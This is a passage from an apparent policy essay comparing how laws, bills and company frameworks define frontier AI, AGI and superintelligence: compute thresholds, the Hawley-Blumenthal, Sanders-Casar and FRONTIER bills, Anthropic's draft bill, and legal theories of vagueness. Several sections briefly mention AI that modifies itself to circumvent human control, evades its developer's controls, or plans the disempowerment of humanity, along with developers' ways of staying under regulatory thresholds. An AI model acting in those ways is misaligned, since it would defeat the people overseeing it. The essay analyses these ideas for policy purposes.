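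Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with California's definition. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26.

If any Claude model exceeded 10^26 operations in training, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish a framework. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A Claude model below 10^26 is not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not require a report on it. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but another company might not. A company that kept all its models below the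 threshold would have no duties under the law.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability, which let them estimate how fast training was becoming more efficient. Their estimate was about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who needs 10^26 operations now to reach some level of ability would need 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The table adds a slower rate for comparison:

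| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold yearly gain | Operations needed, threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

With a sixfold gain a year, a model as capable as one that just meets California's definition today could be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold in about 15 months. With a threefold gain, it would take a little over two years. The rate is uncertain, but at either rate a compute threshold written into a statute would soon be out of date. IUCN's cut-off of 250 mature animals is just as arbitrary, but a population of 250 is about as fragile today as it was when IUCN chose the number.

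Small developers may benefit less than the table suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company would therefore lose some of the gains it measures on its largest models if it tried to build the same ability with a thirtieth of the compute. Kaplan's disclosure is better evidence than the calculation because it concerns models that Anthropic actually built.

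### Too many models above the threshold

Cheaper hardware also lets more developers exceed a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

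If California raised its threshold to 10^27 to spare ordinary developers, the law would cover even fewer of the models that Kaplan described. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover more of them, but also many models that are no longer remarkable. As training becomes cheaper and more efficient, no single threshold can keep the list of covered models short without leaving out capable ones.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the industry. If it were set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could manage that number, and the threshold would suit the EU's definition, which also depends on the most advanced models. However, one company's very large training run would raise the threshold for everyone, and could exempt a rival whose efficient model was just as capable.

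### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is an imprecise measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest defence, argues that regulators should use the thresholds only to find models that deserve a closer look. Under its proposal, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help to decide which safeguards it needs. Regulators would also update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

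Treating the threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that many models above it are harmless. The developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork and testing, and under the EU's system it can contest the classification. The defence is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to examine them. A first filter should therefore be set low enough to catch some harmless models, just as a medical screening test is more useful if it gives a few false alarms than if it misses sick patients.

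By this standard the EU's threshold is still reasonable, because it is ten times lower than California's and the Commission can designate models that it misses. California's threshold has already missed too many models to be a good filter for individual models. It works better for identifying companies, since one large enough training run makes a company a frontier developer even if its other models are small.

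Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. If the most efficient models are exempt from reporting, legislators will get the least evidence about the kind of progress that is making their threshold obsolete. The report treats the choice of which companies the law should cover as one California still has to make.

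### Staying below the threshold

Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a large one, is one of several ways a developer can keep training compute down without giving up much ability. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later changes to the same model, but a distilled model is arguably a new one, and the definition does not mention the model it was distilled from. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators first passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The Commission's guidelines instead count the operations a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

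A developer can also use the computing power after training instead of during it. Many models do better if they reason for longer before answering, and the extra operations don't count as training. GPT-6 Astra's score in ARC Prize's standard setup more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, though its training was the same.

Splitting training into stages is a less effective way to stay under a threshold, because California adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total and the EU counts cumulative compute. But the European Commission's guidelines accept an estimate with an error of up to 30%, so a company that reported 9 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

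California's revenue test creates a different gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing on sale would not count as a large frontier developer, however capable its models were. The test spares start-ups from the heaviest duties, as legislators intended, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

Companies would do most of these things anyway, because computing power is expensive, and nothing suggests that Anthropic trained efficiently in order to stay below 10^26 operations. A rule against deliberate avoidance is difficult to enforce, since a company trying to save money could make the same choices as one trying to escape the law.

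Outsiders also have trouble checking a model's training compute, so the public has to rely on the developer. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that the company initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and revised the guess after the disclosure. Training compute is exact in principle, and an inspector with access to a company's records could check it far more easily than whether a model gives "meaningful" help.

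### Proposals to lower or replace the number

In October 2026, an AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November, he said that leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

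Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure made that comparison look much weaker, at least for Anthropic. If most of the company's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is not absurdly low. Sacks was right that more companies will exceed it and that compliance costs are harder on small ones. A revenue test like California's would address the burden on small companies more directly than a higher compute threshold, which would also exempt some of the most capable models.

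OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a replacement for compute thresholds that takes efficiency into account. He suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. A developer who found a way to reach the same loss with less compute would still reach the same limit.

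*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who was unsure that loss was the right measure but considered it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in response and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not capture anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and programming. Companies would also have to measure it on the same text to compare their results.

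California may come to rely less on compute thresholds. In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and use. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes a proposed power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model "can design its own successor without human input". The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Officials using that power would need to decide how small a human contribution must be before it no longer counts as input, a judgement that a compute threshold does not require.

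## Bills and official texts that name AGI or superintelligence

Unlike laws that rely on compute thresholds, several American texts since 2025 name AGI or superintelligence directly. They include a presidential order about vocabulary and a bill with prison sentences of up to 20 years. A loose definition does little harm if it only leads officials to write a report, but matters much more if it makes someone's work a crime.

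### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all of these characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

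1. It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human performance "across most domains or tasks", including learning and decision-making.
3. It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

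Despite the name, the second part is close to most definitions of AGI, because a system only has to match people to meet it. Superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two of the most capable models on sale in late 2026, would be borderline cases. They probably meet the first part in programming, since an OpenAI model from February could already make progress for tens of hours, but it is less clear whether they meet it in other kinds of work. Whether they meet the second part depends on how an assessor counts domains and whether keeping written notes counts as learning. In the third part, "potentially" and "plausibly" make the test easy to meet, but "unprecedented risks to humanity" makes it hard.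 The assessor would also have to decide what counts as an easy modification, because a developer can quickly give a model new tools or a better memory.

The department would advise Congress on whether AI might reach superintelligence and, if superintelligence "seems likely to arise", propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. Officials could do all of this without deciding whether any existing model qualifies as superintelligence.

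The bill's heaviest duty depends on training compute instead. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the testing and, on request, hand over material such as the model's code and training data. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This threshold is clear, and OpenAI and Anthropic know whether Astra and Fable exceed it, even if the public doesn't.

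The bill also defines "loss-of-control scenario" far too broadly. The term includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that wrote 600 words when its operator had asked for 500 would qualify. The department would have to collect data on how likely such incidents are, and Congress would learn very little from data that included trivial ones.

Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market and that a federal body should be "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties, according to Capitol Releases. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) contrasted the bill with White House warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and help China. A favourable analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, found only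 "a handful of small issues". The analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), valued the bill mainly for keeping the government informed about a fast-changing technology. A bill can serve that purpose even if its definition of superintelligence is imprecise.

### The Pentagon committee and "Super Intelligence"

Congress has enacted one provision on AGI, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon in *S. 2604* (2025), and the final act calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a panel of top officials that will consider the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for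 Law & AI, say it will develop policy on how the Pentagon evaluates and governs such systems and reduces their risks.

AGI is a subject for the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the act required the Pentagon to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and requires the committee to meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. These duties and deadlines don't depend on whether anyone has built AGI, so members who disagree about whether Astra or Fable qualifies can still plan for more capable systems.

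In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Astra and Fable clearly meet this definition, as do spam filters.

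Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The White House said the new term better captured what the technology could do. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that it was already a term of art. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use it only for a frontier model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

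The order makes the term ambiguous, because it now means either all AI or AI far beyond human ability. A promise to "control super intelligence" could apply to all AI systems, including spam filters, or to no existing system. This ambiguity has caused little trouble so far. Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" that includes internal monitoring and outside reviews, but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it is voluntary and that these measures are for frontier systems. The order also does not change the wording of statutes, so a law banning superintelligence would have to supply its own definition.

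### Calls to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes their demand that the ban last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

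That demand does not define superintelligence, so a company could not use it to decide when to stop. Its conditions for lifting the ban are also vague, since people could argue for years about whether a consensus was broad enough. This vagueness matters less in a petition than in a law, because people with different definitions can agree that some system would be too dangerous to build and leave lawmakers to specify it. But a lawmaker cannot cite the signatures as support for one definition, because many signatories may have had a much more powerful system in mind.

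Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced a bill for such a ban in September 2026. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives their aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, set out two separate ways for a system to count as superintelligence. Part of their wording closely follows the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, but theirs is much easier to meet:

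| | Hawley-Blumenthal | Sanders-Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across | "most domains or tasks" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Long-term autonomy | Also required | Not required |
| Potential to escape control by modifying itself | Also required | Not required |
| Ability to disempower humanity | Not mentioned | Sufficient by itself |
| What follows | Advice and options for Congress | A ban, destruction of the system, and up to 20 years in prison |

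Read literally, the Sanders-Casar definition probably already covers Astra and Fable, since both match people across a broad range of mental tasks. Anyone who accepted Chen and colleagues' argument that AI was generally intelligent by early 2026 would almost have to apply the ban.

Sanders and Casar probably did not intend this. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and the pause would add little if the permanent ban already covered the leading models. A court would therefore have some reason to read the definition more narrowly. However, American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids, so the sponsors would be unwise to rely on judges to fix the definition. Restoring the two Hawley-Blumenthal requirements that their bill omits would help.

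The second route covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This is much closer to what the sponsors fear, and on present evidence it would not cover Astra and Fable. But nobody can safely test whether a system could do this, so the new agency, advised by a board of experts, would have to judge from lesser abilities, such as hacking and deception. It might not recognise a dangerous system in time.

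*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book against building superintelligence, handles this problem better. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and adds that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. Inspectors would need to prove only that a developer had broken the limits. Like the EU's compute threshold, those limits would mostly determine when the rules apply, and the definition would mainly explain why the limits exist.

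Critics of a ban include Amodei, who considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. None of these objections depends on the definition, so a better definition would not change his mind.

### The FRONTIER Act and imminent risk

The leading federal bill of late 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not define AGI or superintelligence. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) had called their earlier draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, although industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee.

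Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models so that oversight does not undermine innovation. The bill uses California's figure of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models. Officials could raise that figure but not lower it, even though they must consider efficiency gains under the bill.

The bill is vague again when it deals with risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the largest developers had reduced this risk to an acceptable level. The risk would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed it.

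Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and the only danger was a disaster costing $1 trillion. With a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. The cutoff is 5%, but nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that accurately. The definition also doesn't specify how to weigh lives against dollars, and it allows more risk from a more useful model.

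According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which could mean either that the disaster itself must be close or only that the risk must exist now. If a model could foreseeably help to cause a disaster, the risk arguably exists now, however distant the disaster. On the second reading, then, "imminent" adds nothing, and the secretary could suspend any model that carries a catastrophic risk.

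The choice of reading could determine whether the definition covers Astra and Fable. Under the broader reading they are borderline cases, because much depends on how well their safeguards work. OpenAI had already classified the earlier GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Under the narrower reading both fall outside the definition unless officials have evidence of a coming disaster. Courts would probably prefer the narrower reading, because the broader one makes "imminent" redundant. Congress could settle the question now by adding a few words.

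The bill also requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected to a proposed federal framework because it relied on "measurement and definitions that do not exist", including for loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The paper also warned that Congress might override state laws before the federal system could work. The same concern applies to the FRONTIER Act because it leaves some of the detail to regulations.

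### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, has similar figures for deaths and damage but gives the government less power to act on them. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Outside evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any such risk to the Commerce Department. A federal judge would then make the final decision (BagheeraAltered, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, 2026).

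"Imminent" is probably as vague in Anthropic's draft as in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend a borderline model while the danger was still in dispute, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay on sale until the government had persuaded a judge. That difference may matter more than the definition if the danger is hard to prove, as with biological weapons.

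Anthropic called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that it had recommended to lawmakers since June. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates made similar complaints.

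Amodei went further the following month. Two of the five principles he proposed for legislation are limits on the pace of development and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under his plan, a company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Nobody would need to decide whether any model is AGI, and the length of the wait is easy to check. But someone would have to decide how large an improvement triggers the wait, and how much human involvement makes self-improvement less than "full".

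A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the wait applied to any model that scored at least 10 points higher than its predecessor, and a company built three models that scored 100, 106 and 112. Neither step would trigger a wait, although the third model scored 12 points higher than the first. A better rule would compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait. If the first model had completed a wait, the third would trigger another. Legislators would still have to choose the test and the number of points, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress show how much the choice of method can change the result.

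## What the cases share and where the species comparison fails

Legislators choosing a test for Amodei's waiting period would face much the same task as the officials who decided in 1991 what made a run of salmon distinct. They would have to turn a disputed idea into a test others can apply, and someone would still have to judge the cases the wording didn't settle. The table compares the main rules on both points. The row on the AGI clause covers the version in force from October 2025 to April 2026.

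| Term | Who defines it | Who applies it | What happens in doubt | Who revises it | Who can challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Species" and "endangered" in US law | Congress, with details from two agencies | The same agencies | They use the best available data and explain their choice | Congress, or the agencies for their own policies | States, businesses and conservation groups, in court |
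| Red List grades | IUCN | Assessors | A "precautionary but realistic" choice, or Data Deficient | IUCN | Anyone, on the basis of the criteria |
| AGI in the OpenAI-Microsoft contract | The two companies | OpenAI, then an expert panel | No published rule | The two companies | Either company |
| A doubling of AI progress | Anthropic | Anthropic | An expected doubling counts | Anthropic | Outside reviewers, who cannot overrule it |
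| High and Critical abilities | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI has usually applied the safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI's board, or California's attorney general if OpenAI breaks its framework |
| High-impact models in EU law | EU legislators | The European Commission | A presumption applies above 10^25 operations | The Commission, for the number | The developer |
| Frontier models in California law | The state legislature | Developers, from their own records | No exceptions on either side of 10^26 operations | The legislature, after yearly advice | The attorney general, by seeking penalties |
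| Superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill | Congress | A new agency and the courts | Judges might read the ban narrowly | Congress | Anyone accused under the ban |

Everyone who wrote these rules did so without expert consensus. Biologists had no single species concept when Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, and they still don't. The rules also differ less in precision than one might expect. The Act's phrase "likely to become an endangered species within the foreseeable future" is, if anything, vaguer than a threshold set at a doubling of the pace of progress.

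The rows differ more in how many parties take part. In US wildlife law, Congress writes the definition, an agency applies it, and people who want more or less protection can sue the agency. Anthropic writes its own threshold, decides whether its models have met it, and can revise it afterwards. Outsiders therefore have more reason to distrust Anthropic's decision than an agency's, even though Anthropic's wording is more exact.

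The rule for handling doubtful cases can matter as much as the definition of danger. OpenAI applies its High safeguards for biology as a precaution, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would leave a disputed model on sale. Two regulators could use the same definition and reach opposite results if one has to prove the danger and the other can act until the company disproves it.

### The case for a single definition

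A shared definition of AGI would at least let people compare claims about it. Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for AGI from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that the site has to use criteria it can check, which set a lower bar than many definitions. A reader who puts that date beside one from a survey of researchers may be comparing forecasts of two different events.

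A shared definition could also help rivals make agreements. Companies and countries that promise to pause at AGI need to know that their rivals will pause at the same point. The research organisation RAND has some evidence of what happens without a shared definition, from a crisis exercise it ran six times with participants advising the US president. Participants first learned that China's Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it said represented AGI, and asked for government support.

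*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. They favoured a more aggressive response, one that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, if they thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage from being first.

This is good evidence that officials can talk past each other in a crisis, but weaker evidence that a shared definition would lead them to agree. The participants used their own definitions, so those who already favoured drastic action may have pictured a more powerful system. They also disagreed about questions no definition could settle, such as whether falling behind China was worse than losing control of unsafe AI.

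The third advantage of a single definition is that it would leave less room to pick a convenient test. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call this kind of opportunism "conceptual arbitrage". When a goal is loosely worded, developers can pursue their own version of it, while outsiders assume the system does something it does not.

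However, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals rather than a single definition for the field, and they decline to define AGI themselves. The history of OpenAI's Charter supports this approach. OpenAI used one definition of AGI in its contract with Microsoft and in its promise to help a safer rival, and it had reason to read that definition loosely in the first case and strictly in the second. Exact wording would have prevented these conflicting readings, whether or not the two documents used the same words.

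### The case for several definitions

A word in a law can properly mean different things for different purposes. *Law and Language*, Timothy Endicott's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses an English case from 1951. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor, although the law required vehicles on the road to have pneumatic tyres. Magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, because Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them whatever they carry. The coop was a vehicle under that Act, but it might not be one under a law about parking or insurance.

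Rules about AI also have different purposes. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the point when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from the later stages when people use it widely and when it changes the economy. American factories took two to four decades after they began adopting electricity to become noticeably more productive. AI may spread much faster, but a single AGI threshold still wouldn't suit every stage. A rule against the theft of dangerous models has to take effect at the first stage, while a programme for workers who lose their jobs can wait for evidence from the labour market.

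Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should just define AGI better. They credit Google DeepMind's levels of AGI with separating some of the disagreements, and concede that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the problems they describe. But they doubt that any definition would be enough, because people use the hopes and fears attached to "intelligence" and "generality" to support their demands for power and money. The order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" suggests that this concern is justified.

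Their argument is about research, though, and does not carry over completely to law. Researchers can pursue many goals at once, but a developer has either met a threshold or not. In a footnote, they also accept that strong consensus may be crucial for collective action, and give climate change as an example. Similarly, the parties to a treaty to pause AI development would need one definition of what they had agreed to pause, but would not need to use it in their labour laws.

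### Whether intelligence is one thing

The argument over definitions partly depends on what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views, which it treats as ends of a spectrum. Realists think that intelligence is a single capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists think that it consists of many capacities that cannot usefully be combined into one measure. This pluralism is about intelligence itself, unlike definitional pluralism, which is about the word.

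The best-known realist measure comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It adds up how well a system does in every possible environment, after multiplying each score (V) by a weight (w):

Intelligence = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

The choice of weights can change which system ranks as more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, and one system scores 0.9 and 0.3 in them while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first system is more intelligent, by 0.60 to 0.55. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the second system is more intelligent, by 0.57 to 0.48. A realist has to show that one set of weights is correct, not merely convenient.

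Pluralists point to animals such as desert ants, which find their way home by tracking how far they have walked and in which direction. This works very well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a route, by different methods. Pluralists answer that the "same problem" exists only in the mind of the person comparing the two.

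Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If any way of thinking that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. David Hull similarly complained that pluralism in biology gave no principled way to reject a bad species concept. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, may then be more useful to study.

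Lawmakers can avoid most of this dispute by setting separate thresholds for separate abilities. If pluralists are right, they need separate thresholds anyway. If realists are right, the abilities should tend to improve together, so a highly intelligent system would cross several thresholds at around the same time. But a list of thresholds covers only the dangers lawmakers thought of, so a more general test, such as the EU's list of criteria for designating a model, is a useful backup.

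### What legal theorists say about vagueness

Each of several definitions can be vague, so lawmakers also have to decide how much vagueness to accept. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that vague laws leave some cases for judges to decide at their discretion. He called this feature of rules "open texture", a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had used for the way a word can turn out to be vague in extreme, imagined circumstances. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart meant something different by the term. On this reading, his main point was that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves room for judgement, which is a claim about policy rather than language.

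Both ideas fit the polar bear. Climate change exposed a vagueness in "in danger of extinction" that few people would have noticed in 1973. The Fish and Wildlife Service could then weigh the new circumstances, which is the kind of judgement Hart wanted to preserve.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought that even hard questions of legal rights almost always have a right answer. He denied that terms such as "reasonable care" are vague, because a judge applying them must work out a theory of how much care people owe each other. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to find a law's best meaning instead of accepting any reasonable one. That approach is closer to Dworkin's view than *Chevron* was.

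If Hart is right, judges sometimes impose duties that did not clearly exist when the parties acted. That is a minor problem when an agency lists a fish, because the listing applies only from then on. It would be a serious problem under the Sanders-Casar bill, where a developer could face prison for building a system that nobody knew was covered. The magistrates in the chicken coop case seem to have had a similar concern about punishing someone under an unclear law.

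Endicott nevertheless argues that vague law can be better than precise law, because a precise boundary may be arbitrary and vague wording lets lawmakers leave a decision to someone who knows the particular case. NMFS acted on this reasoning when it refused to set numerical limits for isolated salmon runs, which differ only in degree.

Waldron (2011) argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* that vague wording can guide people, despite the usual complaint that they cannot tell what it requires. His example is an Ohio law that told motorists to drive at a reasonable speed, which guides drivers by telling them to think about which speed suits the conditions. Anthropic's old phrase "significantly help" could work in the same way. Where a pass mark lets a tester stop at the score, a tester who takes this phrase seriously has to ask what a novice lacks and whether the model supplies it.

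Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, says that terms requiring a value judgement work best when people and officials can be expected to apply them alike, and worst when there is good reason to think they will not. Drivers have some idea of what a court would consider reasonable, but Google and the Midas Project applied the phrase "material increase in performance" to the Deep Think update very differently, and no court had said what it meant. Vague wording is therefore riskier in a company's framework than in a traffic law.

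The philosopher Roy Sorensen goes further and denies that vagueness has any function in law. He thinks its defenders confuse it with generality. The word "animal" is general because it covers everything from whales to wasps, but that does not make its boundary unclear. The flexibility Microsoft valued in its qualitative thresholds may likewise come from covering many kinds of harm, and a general but fairly precise threshold could cover them too.

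Sorensen also argues that vague laws put judges in a dishonest position, because in a true borderline case they have to announce a verdict as though there were something to discover. Precautionary activation lets companies avoid this problem. OpenAI could apply its safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex and say honestly that it did not know whether the model had reached High, but Altman gave up that advantage when he announced that it had.

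*The Function of Vagueness in Law* distinguishes a term that could have borderline cases from one that actually has them. "AGI" was vague in the first sense when OpenAI and Microsoft signed their contract in 2019, but this did little harm while every existing system clearly fell short. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, there were borderline cases. A drafter can therefore use a vague term safely for some years if someone replaces it before the first borderline case appears.

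Kaplow treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a matter of cost. Suppose a rule costs 100 units to write and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 9 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after ten decisions. IUCN grades thousands of species, so its numerical criteria were worth writing. OpenAI and Microsoft expected to decide at most once whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so on this reasoning a standard made sense, although that one decision could have been extremely expensive.

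If a rule goes out of date so quickly that lawmakers have to rewrite it every year, it has to apply to roughly a dozen decisions a year to remain the cheaper option. A compute threshold that covers a hundred models would still be cheaper, but one that covers only two or three would not.

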